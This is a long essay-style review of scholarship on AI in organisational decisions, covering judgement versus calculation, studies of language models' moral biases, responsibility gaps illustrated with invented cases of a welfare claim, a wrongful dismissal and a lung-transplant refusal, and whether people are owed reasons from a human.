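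Weber's distinction between formal and substantive rationality does not by itself favour the substantive side. The Dutch official who turned down students he had seen arriving by car was also acting on a value, that grants should go to people who needed them, but the formal rules that replaced him protected students from his guesses about who was rich. The argument works only if organisations need both kinds of rationality and software supplies only one.

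Management writers described decisions as calculations, a form that computers could take over, before today's decision software existed. *Making Choices Rational*, a study of the shared history of AI and organisation theory, traces this idea in both fields to Herbert Simon, who helped to found AI in the 1950s and made decisions the central subject of research on organisations. In his account, a decision-maker lists the alternatives, works out the consequences of each, and compares them. Simon knew that nobody can do this completely, so people settle for an option that is good enough, which he called bounded rationality. He hoped computers would bring organisations closer to the ideal by turning messy problems into a series of well-defined ones.

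*Making Choices Rational* contrasts Simon's account with others. James March pointed out that people at work often ask what someone in their position should do in a situation like this one, without comparing consequences. Robert Burgelman's research on the chip maker Intel describes a change of strategy that was well under way before management formally decided on it. In the "garbage can" model that March developed with Michael Cohen and Johan Olsen, problems, ready-made solutions and people looking for something to decide meet more or less by chance. These accounts support the critics, because they suggest that decisions were never only calculation. But they also give little credit to the managers whose judgement the critics want to protect.

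### How judgement turns into reckoning

Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum give the most detailed version of the management argument in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* (2022). They, too, take judgement to mean attending to the context of a case and to what might follow from each choice. They add that judgement aims, in the words of the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey, "to carry an incomplete situation to its fulfilment". Judging therefore takes imagination and empathy as well as reasoning.

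Dewey thought that judging means working out the standard while dealing with the case, so someone who merely applies a finished standard is not judging. Owen's caseworker may not know beforehand whether funeral money counts as savings. She works out what the savings limit is for by imagining what a refusal would do to Owen, and what a waiver would mean for the claimant who put a funeral on a credit card. Reckoning, by contrast, takes the data as correct and the values as settled before the case arrives.

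Moser and colleagues infer that judgement can include reckoning, but not the reverse. The caseworker can add up a bank balance while she thinks about Owen, but adding up the balance does not involve thinking about him. They also give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when some governments used models of the epidemic but kept questioning the data and weighing the social and economic costs of each measure. Other governments let figures such as the reproduction number and hospital capacity determine what they did. Moser and colleagues do not compare how the two groups of countries fared, so the example explains the distinction but does not show that judgement led to better results.

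If judgement can't be reduced to reckoning, an organisation can combine the two in a machine only by changing the judgement. Moser and colleagues call this ontological assimilation (ontology is the study of what kinds of things exist). If the welfare office wants its software to handle the hardship waiver, for example, the designers might define undue hardship as more than £1,000 in medical or funeral bills paid within the last 30 days. This rule is clear and reasonably fair, but it excludes Owen, whose mother's funeral is next week and who hasn't yet paid for it. After a few years, new caseworkers may think that this is simply what hardship means, and no longer treat its meaning as an open question.

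Moser and colleagues go on to describe three scenarios:

- **Reckoning leads.** Organisations leave decisions to AI systems, and people's sense of what is right gradually becomes algorithmic.
- **People stay in control.** AI is a tool that developers build to serve human values, and human judgement steers decisions.
- **The two are already mixed.** People and algorithms shape decisions together, and the technology is changing people's moral outlook while they believe they control it.

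They think the last describes the present, and that people who believe they are in control are likely to end up led by reckoning. In MIT Sloan Management Review, they warn managers that "right" may come to mean only the correct result of a calculation.

Their evidence for the moral change is thin. Fitness trackers encourage wearers to think of health as a set of numbers. Several drivers near Marseille trusted out-of-date navigation systems and drove into the harbour. Children who use voice assistants have picked up a commanding tone that their parents find rude. This last example comes closest to a change in morals, but it concerns manners. None of the examples shows how people in an organisation judged cases before and after software arrived.

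### The case against responsible AI

Many developers and governments hope to avoid such losses by building ethics into AI, but Moser and colleagues think this may hasten them. They examine three approaches that the computer scientist Virginia Dignum describes in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

One approach translates values into technical requirements. A team identifies what society values, decides how the system should handle moral questions, and links each value to a software function. Moser and colleagues consider this the plainest form of ontological assimilation, since a programmer can implement fairness only after somebody has chosen a definition of it. People would first have to agree that morality consists of general principles, and then agree on which version of those principles is correct.

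Another approach is to try to give the system its own capacity for moral reasoning. Some designs choose at random between two bad options, so that nobody has deliberately chosen either. Others learn from surveys such as the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Moser and colleagues object that this turns judgement into a popular vote, because what people prefer does not settle what is right.

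The remaining approach is to regulate the people who build and use the machine, through codes of conduct and oversight, rather than change the machine itself. Moser and colleagues cite business ethics research that found such codes did little to control behaviour.

They warn that these efforts reassure people. If a welfare office buys a system certified as ethical, its managers have less reason to ask what "hardship" meant before the designers defined it. They may then hand over decisions they would not have given to a system they distrusted.

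The first half of this argument is persuasive, at least for software that works from explicit definitions. The second half predicts how managers will behave, but Moser and colleagues offer no data on whether certified systems make managers less careful. Dropping the ethical requirements would not bring judgement back either, because the office would still have the software. Some safeguards, such as a hardship clause that sends unusual claims to a caseworker, also leave judgement with people.

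They recommend using AI only for reckoning tasks, leaving judgement to people, and teaching more judgement in business schools. Like automating only the easy cases, this division of work requires someone to be able to tell the two kinds of task apart beforehand.

It is also odd that calculation can replace judgement if the two are so different. People still choose what a system is for, what data it uses and what to do with its output, and all of this takes judgement. The Dutch student grants suggest how replacement can happen. The designers still used judgement about the rules, but nobody judged the individual student unless that student objected.

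### What language models change

Moser and colleagues argue that two kinds of machine learning cannot work without goals and categories defined beforehand. One kind learns from labelled examples, much like a statistical model trained on old benefit claims. The other tries actions and keeps those that bring it closer to a goal people have set.

This describes language models less well. Developers train them mainly to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, then adjust them using human ratings and rewards for completed tasks. Such a model can process Owen's letter and generate text about whether the savings limit was meant to cover this kind of money. It can also bring up fairness to other claimants, even if nobody listed it as a factor. Machines are no longer limited to the categories and values that designers chose in advance, and their output can depend on context.

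Language models still work by performing mathematical operations on digitised data. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to deny that machines judge, but their conclusion does not follow without another premise, since a brain also works through small physical steps, none of which is a judgement. Smith avoids this problem because his objection concerns commitment to the world, and he does not claim that only humans can judge.

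Ontological assimilation persists too, because organisations partly do it to themselves. Managers who use a language model will want similar claims to get similar answers, so they will probably write instructions on what counts as hardship. The more exact those instructions are, the more the model will work like the old written rule.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges but not the model, which followed precedent. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like a human judge, but did not succeed.

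In Weber's terms, the model was formally rational, but that does not settle whether the judges decided better. Their sympathy could be seen as attention to the person in front of them or as a bias that helps likeable defendants.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with samples of Americans on moral dilemmas. The models showed a stronger bias towards inaction than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question, which did not happen with people. The likely cause was the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. These reversals bear on Smith's idea of commitment, because someone who cares how a dilemma turns out should give the same advice whether the question is about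 acting or holding back.

Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so the results may no longer hold. The method is still useful because an office could reword its own claims and count how often the answer changes.

### Deciding badly and not caring

This literature contains two complaints about machines. The first is that they decide worse than people, at least when a case is unusual or values conflict. The second is that they lack a stance towards the world, so what they produce is not judgement, however good it is. Evidence against the first complaint does little to weaken the second. For example, the model Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. This is evidence that a machine can choose well, but Smith could accept it without conceding that the model cared about anything.

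The complaint that machines do not care about outcomes is connected to the complaint that they make errors if caring improves decisions. A person who cares about the outcome may check a suspicious document or keep going when the instructions run out. If so, machines should do worst on cases their designers did not foresee, which researchers can test. If machines did as well on those cases as on others, their lack of care would no longer be a reason to expect errors.

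Someone could still say that the stance matters in itself. Imagine that two offices both grant Owen's waiver. In one, a caseworker worried about him over lunch, while in the other a language model handled the claim in seconds. Either way, Owen has the same money and the same written reasons. Anyone who thinks he is worse off in the second office has to say what he lacks, perhaps somebody who answers for the decision, or recognition from another person. Those are separate arguments that a theory of what judgement is does not settle. The same question arises with people, since a bored caseworker might have granted the waiver without a thought for Owen.

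### An exchange about managers

In 2026, two scholars at Kozminski University in Warsaw exchanged views on how this dispute applies to organisations. In *The Optimization Trap*, Jemielniak argues that AI often makes organisations less rational even when it makes their predictions more accurate. For him, a rational organisation does more than find the best route to a fixed goal. It also notices when its categories no longer fit, looks at problems in new ways, and asks whether its goals are worth pursuing. Jemielniak supports this with Simon's bounded rationality, although *Making Choices Rational* treats Simon as a source of the calculating view. Both readings have some basis, because Simon rejected perfect optimisation but still described decisions as a choice of means to ends.

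Jemielniak describes four ways in which AI weakens judgement in organisations. The first is that software optimises a measurable stand-in for the real goal. An American healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how much care they needed. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. The better it predicted cost, the more efficiently it repeated this error. The second is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The third is that software strips cases of context, as when American welfare systems denied benefits to homeless people who had no fixed address to enter. The fourth is what Jemielniak calls the suppression of reflexive judgement, in which precise answers discourage people from asking whether they are pursuing the right target. He wants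 organisations to stop treating AI as an upgrade to their rationality, but not to abandon it.

Przegalińska (2026), in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, accepts that these problems are real. But she objects that Jemielniak relies on a picture of AI that researchers have largely moved beyond, and that he compares it with an idealised account of human judgement in organisations. She would rather ask how to design and govern systems in which people and machines complement each other.

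Her first objection is largely right. The newest work in Jemielniak's reference list dates from 2020, and his examples are scoring tools and rule-based systems. He writes that AI cannot ask whether someone has framed a problem correctly, but a language model can raise that question if an organisation lets it, though the organisation decides whether to act on the answer. His point about stand-in goals holds up better, because a language model told to clear claims within ten days can pursue the wrong target as easily as an older system can. Many organisations also still use the older systems.

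The objection that Jemielniak idealises human judgement also has merit. He cites the garbage-can model, in which organisations often find out what they want only after they have acted. He treats this as the nature of institutional life, but managers who work this way are hardly examining their premises calmly. People also chased bad measures long before AI. Donald Campbell warned in the 1970s that using a number to make decisions distorts the process it monitors, and university rankings had this effect without any machine learning. Jemielniak replies in effect that algorithms make the problem worse because they optimise for a target more thoroughly and on a larger scale. That is plausible, but he doesn't compare any organisation before and after it adopted AI.

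The preprint *Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation* argues for machines that do not imitate people. If human thinking is noisy and biased, a partner with the same faults adds little. This argument fits the evidence that experts are inconsistent, except where their differences are about values.

Enstroem (2026) takes a less one-sided position than Jemielniak. *The hollowing of the manager* proposes the term "bounded agency" for the way algorithms and office procedures together limit what managers can decide. Depending on the arrangement, a system may displace or suppress a manager's moral judgement, or it may sustain or amplify it. This is a theory rather than a finding, but it suggests that comparing the same manager under different arrangements is better than comparing AI with an ideal manager.

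According to a 2026 commentary from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, AI makes old failings in organisations visible and measurable, so that people can do something about them. The healthcare algorithm, for example, applied one formula to every patient, which let researchers find the error and measure its size. If hundreds of doctors had made the same mistake informally, it would have been much harder to trace. But somebody still had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, and because the algorithm predicted cost well, its users had little reason to ask.

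## Whether anyone is responsible when a machine decides

People who suffer a wrong decision usually want to know who is responsible for it, which can mean three things. Someone is legally liable if a court can make them pay or punish them. Someone deserves blame if they did wrong and have no good excuse. And someone is answerable if others can rightly ask them to justify what happened. People are often responsible in one of these senses but not another. An employer who did nothing wrong may have to pay for damage that a careless employee caused, and a surgeon whose patient dies in a well-run operation still owes the family an explanation.

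Some philosophers argue that machines create responsibility gaps, situations in which it seems right to hold someone responsible but no one is a fitting target. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which kind of responsibility they mean.

### The argument from knowledge and control

The debate goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it lists what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its behaviour as it works. The argument runs roughly as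 follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could control what happened.
2. A learning system changes its own rules through experience, so the people who make and use it can neither predict nor control what it does in a particular case.
3. Those people are therefore not responsible for what it does in that case.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
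5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias mostly defends the second premise. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it, so any error is the programmer's. The designer of a neural network, a program that stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers, can only test it from outside. Some systems also keep learning after installation. One of Matthias's examples is the controller for a group of lifts in an office tower, which has to keep adapting as traffic in the building changes and can improve only by trying things that sometimes fail. If it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer can reply that the controller had altered its own settings since delivery.

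Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so he concludes that morality and law have to deal with the gap in responsibility. He treats moral and legal responsibility together, which may make the gap look wider than it is.

### A wrongful dismissal

In an invented case, a lift-repair company has to cut 30 of its 400 technicians. It uses a model, bought from a software vendor, that predicts each technician's output from job records and keeps learning from new ones. The model gives Ines one of the lowest scores, and the company dismisses her. She had completed fewer repairs because she spent the spring training two recruits. The model had learned that a falling repair count usually comes before poor work. Company policy is to count training in an employee's favour, so dismissing her was a mistake by the company's own standards.

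| | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Arun, the vendor's developer | How the model learns, and that about one low score in ten is wrong; nothing about Ines | The design and first training of the model, but not what it learned later |
| Tom, the personnel manager | Ines's name and score, but not why her repair count fell | Could take any name off the list; had two hours for all 30 |
| Helen, the chief executive | That about three of the 30 would be mistakes, but not which three | Whether to use the model, and how much time Tom had |
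| The company | Training hours in one department's files, scores in another's | The whole procedure |

Matthias's second premise fits Ines's score. Nobody predicted it, and Arun can say what the lift manufacturer said.

The first premise is weaker. Tom did not know about the recruits, but he could have rung Ines's supervisor and found out. People often deserve blame for what they failed to check, so ignorance excuses them only if nobody could reasonably have expected them to know better. Matthias considers having a person check the machine's output, but rejects the idea because engineers build many of these systems for places without an expert, such as a rural clinic that screens for lung cancer, or for tasks too fast for anyone to follow. Neither reason applies to a list of redundancies, which Tom could have checked in 30 hours at an hour per name. He deserves some blame if he had the time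 and did not use it, but more of the blame is Helen's if she gave him only two hours. The company may blame Tom either way because he signed the list, but that does not show that he deserves it.

Helen knew that roughly three people would lose their jobs by mistake. Matthias thinks that statistical knowledge like this does not settle who is responsible, because it guarantees nothing about any single case. This seems too generous as an excuse. A shopkeeper who sells 30 ladders knowing that three will break cannot plead that she didn't know which three. Helen's defence depends on whether she had a good enough reason to take the risk and whether she took reasonable steps to find the mistakes. Her decision looks defensible if managers left to themselves would have chosen six people wrongly, but much less so if she only wanted to save them time.

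Someone deserves blame for Ines's dismissal unless everyone involved took reasonable care. Even if they all did, the company may still be liable, and somebody can still answer her questions.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias identified only one of four responsibility gaps. They call this one the culpability gap, which arises when a harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. It worries them because the prospect of blame makes people careful, victims may find it harder to get compensation, and people need somewhere to direct their resentment.

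The moral accountability gap arises when someone cannot explain why they did something. People ask each other for such explanations every day, often with no thought of blame. When Ines asks Tom why he chose her, he can tell her the score but not what produced it. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be equally unable to answer a patient. The gap can arise even when the decision is right. If the model had correctly identified a technician who does poor work, Tom would still have been unable to explain the choice.

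Officials also have a duty to justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, that can question and judge them. Suppose Ines works for a city council instead of a company. Councillors can question Tom, but a private vendor may have made the important choices and may refuse to disclose how its system works. Public bodies also pass data to one another, so a citizen may be unable to find out which of them introduced an error. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this the public accountability gap.

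The active responsibility gap arises before anything has gone wrong, when people do not do what they should to prevent harm. Some do not see that they have this duty. Arun may think his job is to make accurate predictions and that what customers do with them is their own affair. Others know their duty but lack the ability or motivation to carry it out, as Tom might if he had not been trained to question a score and his boss wanted the list signed by lunchtime.

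A secretive vendor or a two-hour deadline would cause much of the same trouble if the software used a simple written rule instead of a learned one. For the same reason, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that any one technical or legal remedy would be enough. Software that explained its scores would help Tom to answer Ines, but would not give him time to act on the explanation. A new liability rule might get her compensation without an explanation. They would rather design the whole arrangement for "meaningful human control", so that it follows the relevant human reasons and suits the capacities of the people in it. At the lift company, that would mean counting training as a reason to keep someone and giving managers time to look. This is good advice, but it does not specify how much time Helen should have allowed.

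Other philosophers want to clarify the concept. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that people strongly intuit should be assigned. He thinks that using one name for all four problems invites confusion, because solving one can leave another unsolved. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Ines's case has elements of both, since the training department had the facts and Tom had the power to change the list.

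### Compensation and punishment

Ines may be able to get compensation without anyone proving who was to blame. An ordinary negligence claim would be difficult, as Danaher explains in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and many legal tests depend on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Foreseeability is hard to show when a system has learned something its maker never expected.

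Lawmakers have ways to close this gap. Under vicarious liability, one party pays for what another did, and under strict liability the victim does not have to prove that the harm was foreseeable. A public insurance fund could also pay victims directly. The problem is smaller in a dismissal, because an employee would normally bring the claim against her employer, whether a person or a machine chose her for dismissal.

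Danaher thinks punishment is a harder problem. He cites experiments suggesting that people want wrongdoers to suffer in proportion to what they deserve, even when they say they favour punishment as a deterrent. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish. But the robot probably lacks the beliefs, intentions and moral understanding needed to deserve punishment. Its makers did not intend the harm and were not reckless or grossly negligent, and if the team was large, any remaining blame is divided among many people. Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for this situation, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves to be punished.

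Someone who believes in retribution might reply that this is not a gap, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but he thinks the mismatch between what people want and what justice allows causes trouble. He fears that the public will find scapegoats or lose trust in the law, although he thinks the mismatch might also make people more willing to listen to opponents of retribution.

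One proposed solution is to treat executives like military commanders, who are responsible for what their troops do. Danaher gives the cautionary example of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The Americans executed him for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them. A similar rule for companies would give Helen a strong reason to check the list, but it would also punish her for Ines's dismissal even if Helen had done everything anyone could ask of her.

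Danaher is writing about robots that injure or kill people. A wrongful dismissal is seldom a crime, so the retribution gap applies to Ines's case only in a mild form. Her colleagues may still want somebody to lose their job over her dismissal, and Tom is the most obvious candidate. An AI agent could write her an apology, but sacking the agent would satisfy few people unless they thought it had something to lose.

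### Many hands

Organisations caused harm with no obvious culprit long before learning machines existed. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. Da Silva repeats the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. An official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy about checks and management, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to justify a penalty that matched the disaster.

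A group can even make a decision that all its members oppose. In another of Pettit's examples, a three-person committee at an employee-owned firm has to decide whether to cut pay to finance safety measures. The members agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measures would work and the staff can bear the cut, and they vote on each question separately. Suppose one member doubts the danger, another doubts the measures, and the third thinks the staff cannot afford the cut. Every question passes by two votes to one, so the cut goes ahead, even though each member can truthfully tell an angry employee that they were against it.

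Pettit and others take such cases as a reason to hold the group itself responsible. That reasoning fits Ines's case quite well. No individual at the lift company had both the facts and the power to act on them, but the company had her training hours on file and controlled every step of the procedure. It can also give her back her job, pay her lost wages and change how it selects people for redundancy.

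Some people doubt that a group can be to blame. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich classes groups with computer programs, as agents that can act but cannot be responsible. Danaher observes that after the 2008 financial crisis, fines for banks did not satisfy the public, who wanted to see bankers punished. These doubts are about blame, though. Ines can get her wages and an explanation from the company whether or not a company can deserve to suffer.

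AI may worsen the old problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that it adds participants and a new kind of opacity. Investigators could ask a ferry's crew what they were thinking, but they can't get such an account from a statistical model. They can, however, rerun a saved copy of the model with Ines's training hours counted as repairs and see whether she still ranks near the bottom, an experiment they could not perform on a manager's memory.

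### Whether there is a gap, and whether it matters

*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, a handbook chapter, separates sceptics who doubt that responsibility gaps exist from writers who accept them but see little cause for concern. *Responsibility gaps and technology* takes the sceptical view and argues that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in advanced technology.

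Sceptics about responsibility gaps often trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have had no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) describe this strategy but leave open whether such gaps exist. They also cite Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, who hold that in every disputed case, either someone is indirectly responsible or the harm is blameless.

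The comparison with the driver helps only if Helen's earlier choice was also wrong. If she bought the model carelessly, she is to blame for Ines's dismissal. If she chose it after finding that it made half as many mistakes as her managers, nobody is to blame, much as nobody is to blame when a storm destroys a house.

Ines might object that storms do not choose people from a list. Her objection is fair where there is a gap in Himmelreich's sense, which requires that an agent such as a computer program did something, that no one is responsible for it, and that a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. If Tom had picked Ines himself after a glance at the repair counts, he would have deserved blame for not asking why hers had fallen. The model did much the same, so handing him its list may have left no one to blame. But if he had asked all the right questions and a clerk's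 typing error had misled him, he would have been blameless, and a machine making the same error would leave no gap.

Other writers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are especially troubling. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took all reasonable precautions. Society accepts this as long as engineers keep the overall risk, and the risk to each person, as low as feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for a learning system. In the lift company, somebody would first have to decide how many wrongful dismissals out of 30 are acceptable and how many hours of checking are enough.

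Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, holds that autonomous systems may create responsibility gaps, but that these need not be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that this makes no sense, because anyone who understands the words "responsibility" and "gap" must see that something is wrong. He compares speaking of an unproblematic gap to speaking of calamities that bother nobody.

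This shows at most that "gap" is a loaded word. Königs could speak of harms for which no one deserves blame, and the disagreement would remain. It is more useful to ask what Ines would still lack if the company gave her back her job and her lost wages, told her what went wrong and corrected the model. She would lack only a person to resent. The benefits of blame that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list can mostly be had in other ways, since liability can make companies careful and compensate victims, and an honest explanation helps people make sense of what happened. Königs's view is fairly convincing here, provided the company does these things. If Helen could correct the mistake but refuses, Ines has a new, ordinary grievance, and Helen is to blame for it.

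### Answering without being at fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has proposed two ways in which someone could be answerable even when nobody is at fault. In his earlier work, he assumed that gaps exist and argued that people can close some of them by taking on answerability, much as they take on an obligation by making a promise. If Helen told Ines, "I will answer for this," she would then owe her an explanation, and perhaps an apology and a check that the mistake did not happen again. She could not make herself blameworthy this way, because blame requires fault and an announcement cannot create it. Not just anyone could volunteer, and an offer from a stranger who had nothing to do with the model might even insult Ines.

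Nyholm and Lang make a similar proposal for opaque AI in health care. They want the people involved to voluntarily take some responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. People may decline, however, which weakens such proposals. A company can make answerability part of a job, so that whoever runs the redundancy programme agrees in advance to face the people who are dismissed, but taking responsibility is then not quite voluntary.

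Kiener's later view, set out in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), makes volunteers unnecessary. He argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. He claims that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they met that obligation perfectly. His main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Drivers have a duty to prevent accidents, so the child's parents may ask this driver what happened, and it would be callous of him to say that it was bad luck and nothing to do with him.

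Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason for doing something does not vanish when someone fails to do it. A parent who has reason to take the children to the beach today but cannot still has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, a driver who tried to avoid hitting anyone and failed still has to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof, and most philosophers do not recognise this kind of answerability. It also differs from strict liability in law. A driver who shows that he took every care has answered the family and escapes blame, but under strict liability he would still have to pay or face punishment.

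With AI, many people meet both of Kiener's conditions. In one of his examples, Carol's software for a driverless car sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan has fitted the car with tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. Neither fault would cause a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. A smaller contribution may make someone's duty to answer less pressing, but does not remove it.

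On this view, Arun, Tom, Helen and whoever failed to pass on the training records are all answerable to Ines for her dismissal. This fits the sense that none of them may simply walk away. But Kiener allows that people can answer just by saying that they did their best and that the failure was beyond their control. Ines might receive four such replies and still not know why she lost her job. Kiener recognises that having so many responsible people is difficult to deal with in practice. Ines needs one person who can put the four accounts together, and a company could appoint that person before it dismissed anybody.

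It is also unclear how far back the obligation to guard against harm goes. A vendor that sells software for choosing whom to dismiss plainly ought to guard against wrongful dismissals. A laboratory is further removed if it trained a general language model that a customer later used for this purpose. Kiener's argument cannot settle whether the laboratory's engineers owe Ines an answer without an account of the laboratory's obligations.

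### A reason to want gaps

Mainz and colleagues argue that a responsibility gap can be a good thing. Their main example is close to Owen's welfare office. A government must choose whether human officials or an AI system will decide applications for financial aid. Both are equally accurate, and both sometimes refuse people who are entitled to the money. The government has at least one reason to choose the AI system, even though choosing the officials might seem better because somebody would then be responsible for each mistake. The reason is that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the official.

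Part of the harm to the official comes from consequences such as guilt or losing a job. Mainz and colleagues believe that being a wrongdoer is also bad in itself. They ask the reader to imagine that two girls, Anna and Dora, are in hospital with identical injuries after a fight. One attacked and the other defended herself, but neither girl remembers which she did, and nobody will ever find out. They expect Anna's parents would still hope she was not the attacker. If so, it is better for Anna not to have done wrong, even if doing wrong would have had no consequences for her.

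They present this as only one reason among others, and say it is compatible with avoiding responsibility gaps in most real cases. It applies only to mistakes for which the official would have been at fault, since an innocent mistake makes nobody a wrongdoer. Tom could benefit. Other writers have argued that gaps can spare people the psychological burden of tragic choices, and picking 30 colleagues to lose their jobs must come close to one. But Ines gains nothing and may lose someone to hold to account. Tom could also avoid doing wrong if Helen gave him 30 hours for the list instead of two, which would make Ines's dismissal less likely too.

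### Losing the credit

If machines can relieve people of blame, they may also take away credit. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) examines Danaher and Nyholm's argument that automation makes work less meaningful by leaving people fewer chances to achieve something. They call this loss an achievement gap. In their account, an achievement is greater if the result is valuable, came from the person's actions and not from luck, and required effort or sacrifice. It may also be greater if the person acted freely.

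Imagine that Tom used to be good at picking applicants who would make good technicians. The company now uses a model to choose them, and the new recruits are better than his. Tom cannot take much credit, because he only clicked on the names at the top. Arun cannot take much either, because he had never heard of any of the applicants. The reasons Matthias gives for not blaming them for a bad recruit are also reasons not to credit them for a good one.

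*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but finds several ambiguities in the claim that it creates an achievement gap comparable to the responsibility gap. The two gaps clearly differ, because Ines has a complaint when nobody answers for her dismissal, whereas no one is wronged when a model finds an excellent recruit and nobody earns the credit. Tom has still lost something he valued, which neither a liability rule nor an offer to take responsibility can restore.

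Scripter distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, in which automation may open achievement gaps, from a stronger one. The weak version is easy to accept, since Tom's case would be an example. To show that workers as a whole have less to be proud of, one would also have to count the achievements that automation makes possible. If the company let its technicians use the hours saved by software to train recruits, Ines might have more to be proud of than before, though only if that work no longer counted against her in the model.

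## Whether people are owed reasons from a human being

Ines had grounds for complaint because her dismissal was a mistake. Some philosophers and lawyers think people can also have grounds for complaint about a correct decision if a machine made it.

In an invented case, Frank and Bridget have badly scarred lungs, and both ask their hospital for a lung transplant. Both also have failing kidneys, and only about 15% of such patients survive the first year after the operation. Donor lungs are scarce, so the hospital turns down anyone whose chance of surviving that year is below 50%. Dr Haas spends an evening with Frank's file, decides against the operation and writes to tell him why. The hospital turns Bridget down based on a statistical model's score, and its software generates a letter explaining why. Both letters are equally clear and cite the same facts. Specialists who later examine the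 files agree with both refusals.

Dr Haas would not have given Bridget the lungs either. If she is worse off than Frank, it must be because of how the hospital reached its decision.

### Someone to bear the weight

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that Bridget lacks recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to anyone simply as a person, as opposed to earned esteem. Susienka thinks that when a decision affects someone's life, health or liberty, this respect requires a moral agent to "bear the moral weight" of that decision. The agent must endorse this decision for this person, knowing what it will do to their life, instead of passing on a result. In her view, AI cannot do this because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.

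Her argument applies mainly where a role already creates duties between particular people, such as a doctor and patient or a judge and defendant. Bridget's doctors had a duty to her and left it to a model. Susienka thinks this also harms the doctors, because people who hand over such decisions stop seeing themselves as responsible for how their institutions treat others. A judge who has to impose a life sentence may begin to wonder whether the law is too harsh, and a court that automated its sentences would lose that occasion to question the law.

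The obvious difficulty is that Dr Haas might feel nothing. Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about another person ought not to leave anyone unmoved, so a doctor who refuses forty patients in an afternoon without a thought for any of them fails Frank too. Her position is consistent but hard to turn into a rule, because a hospital can assign a doctor to every file but cannot order the doctor to care. The caring also may not have to happen when somebody decides the individual case. The doctors who chose the 50% limit may have agonised over it, though Susienka could answer that they had never heard of Bridget and so were not thinking of her.

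### Proper consideration

Many scholars believe that transparent systems are morally better than opaque ones, whose workings even experts cannot follow, but they disagree about why. Grant, Behrends and Basl, in *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2025), offer an explanation based on the "duties of consideration" that decision-makers owe to the people they decide about. These duties are partly epistemic, concerning what decision-makers believe and on what grounds, and partly practical, concerning how they act on those beliefs.

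Dr Haas knows that Frank's kidneys are failing, understands why this makes a transplant dangerous, and refuses him one for that reason. The staff responsible for refusing Bridget may know only that her score fell below the limit. If the model is opaque, they have considered her score but not her condition. An opaque score can even hinder a conscientious doctor. If Bridget's doctor notices that Bridget is unusually fit for her age, the doctor cannot tell whether to raise the score without knowing whether it already takes fitness into account.

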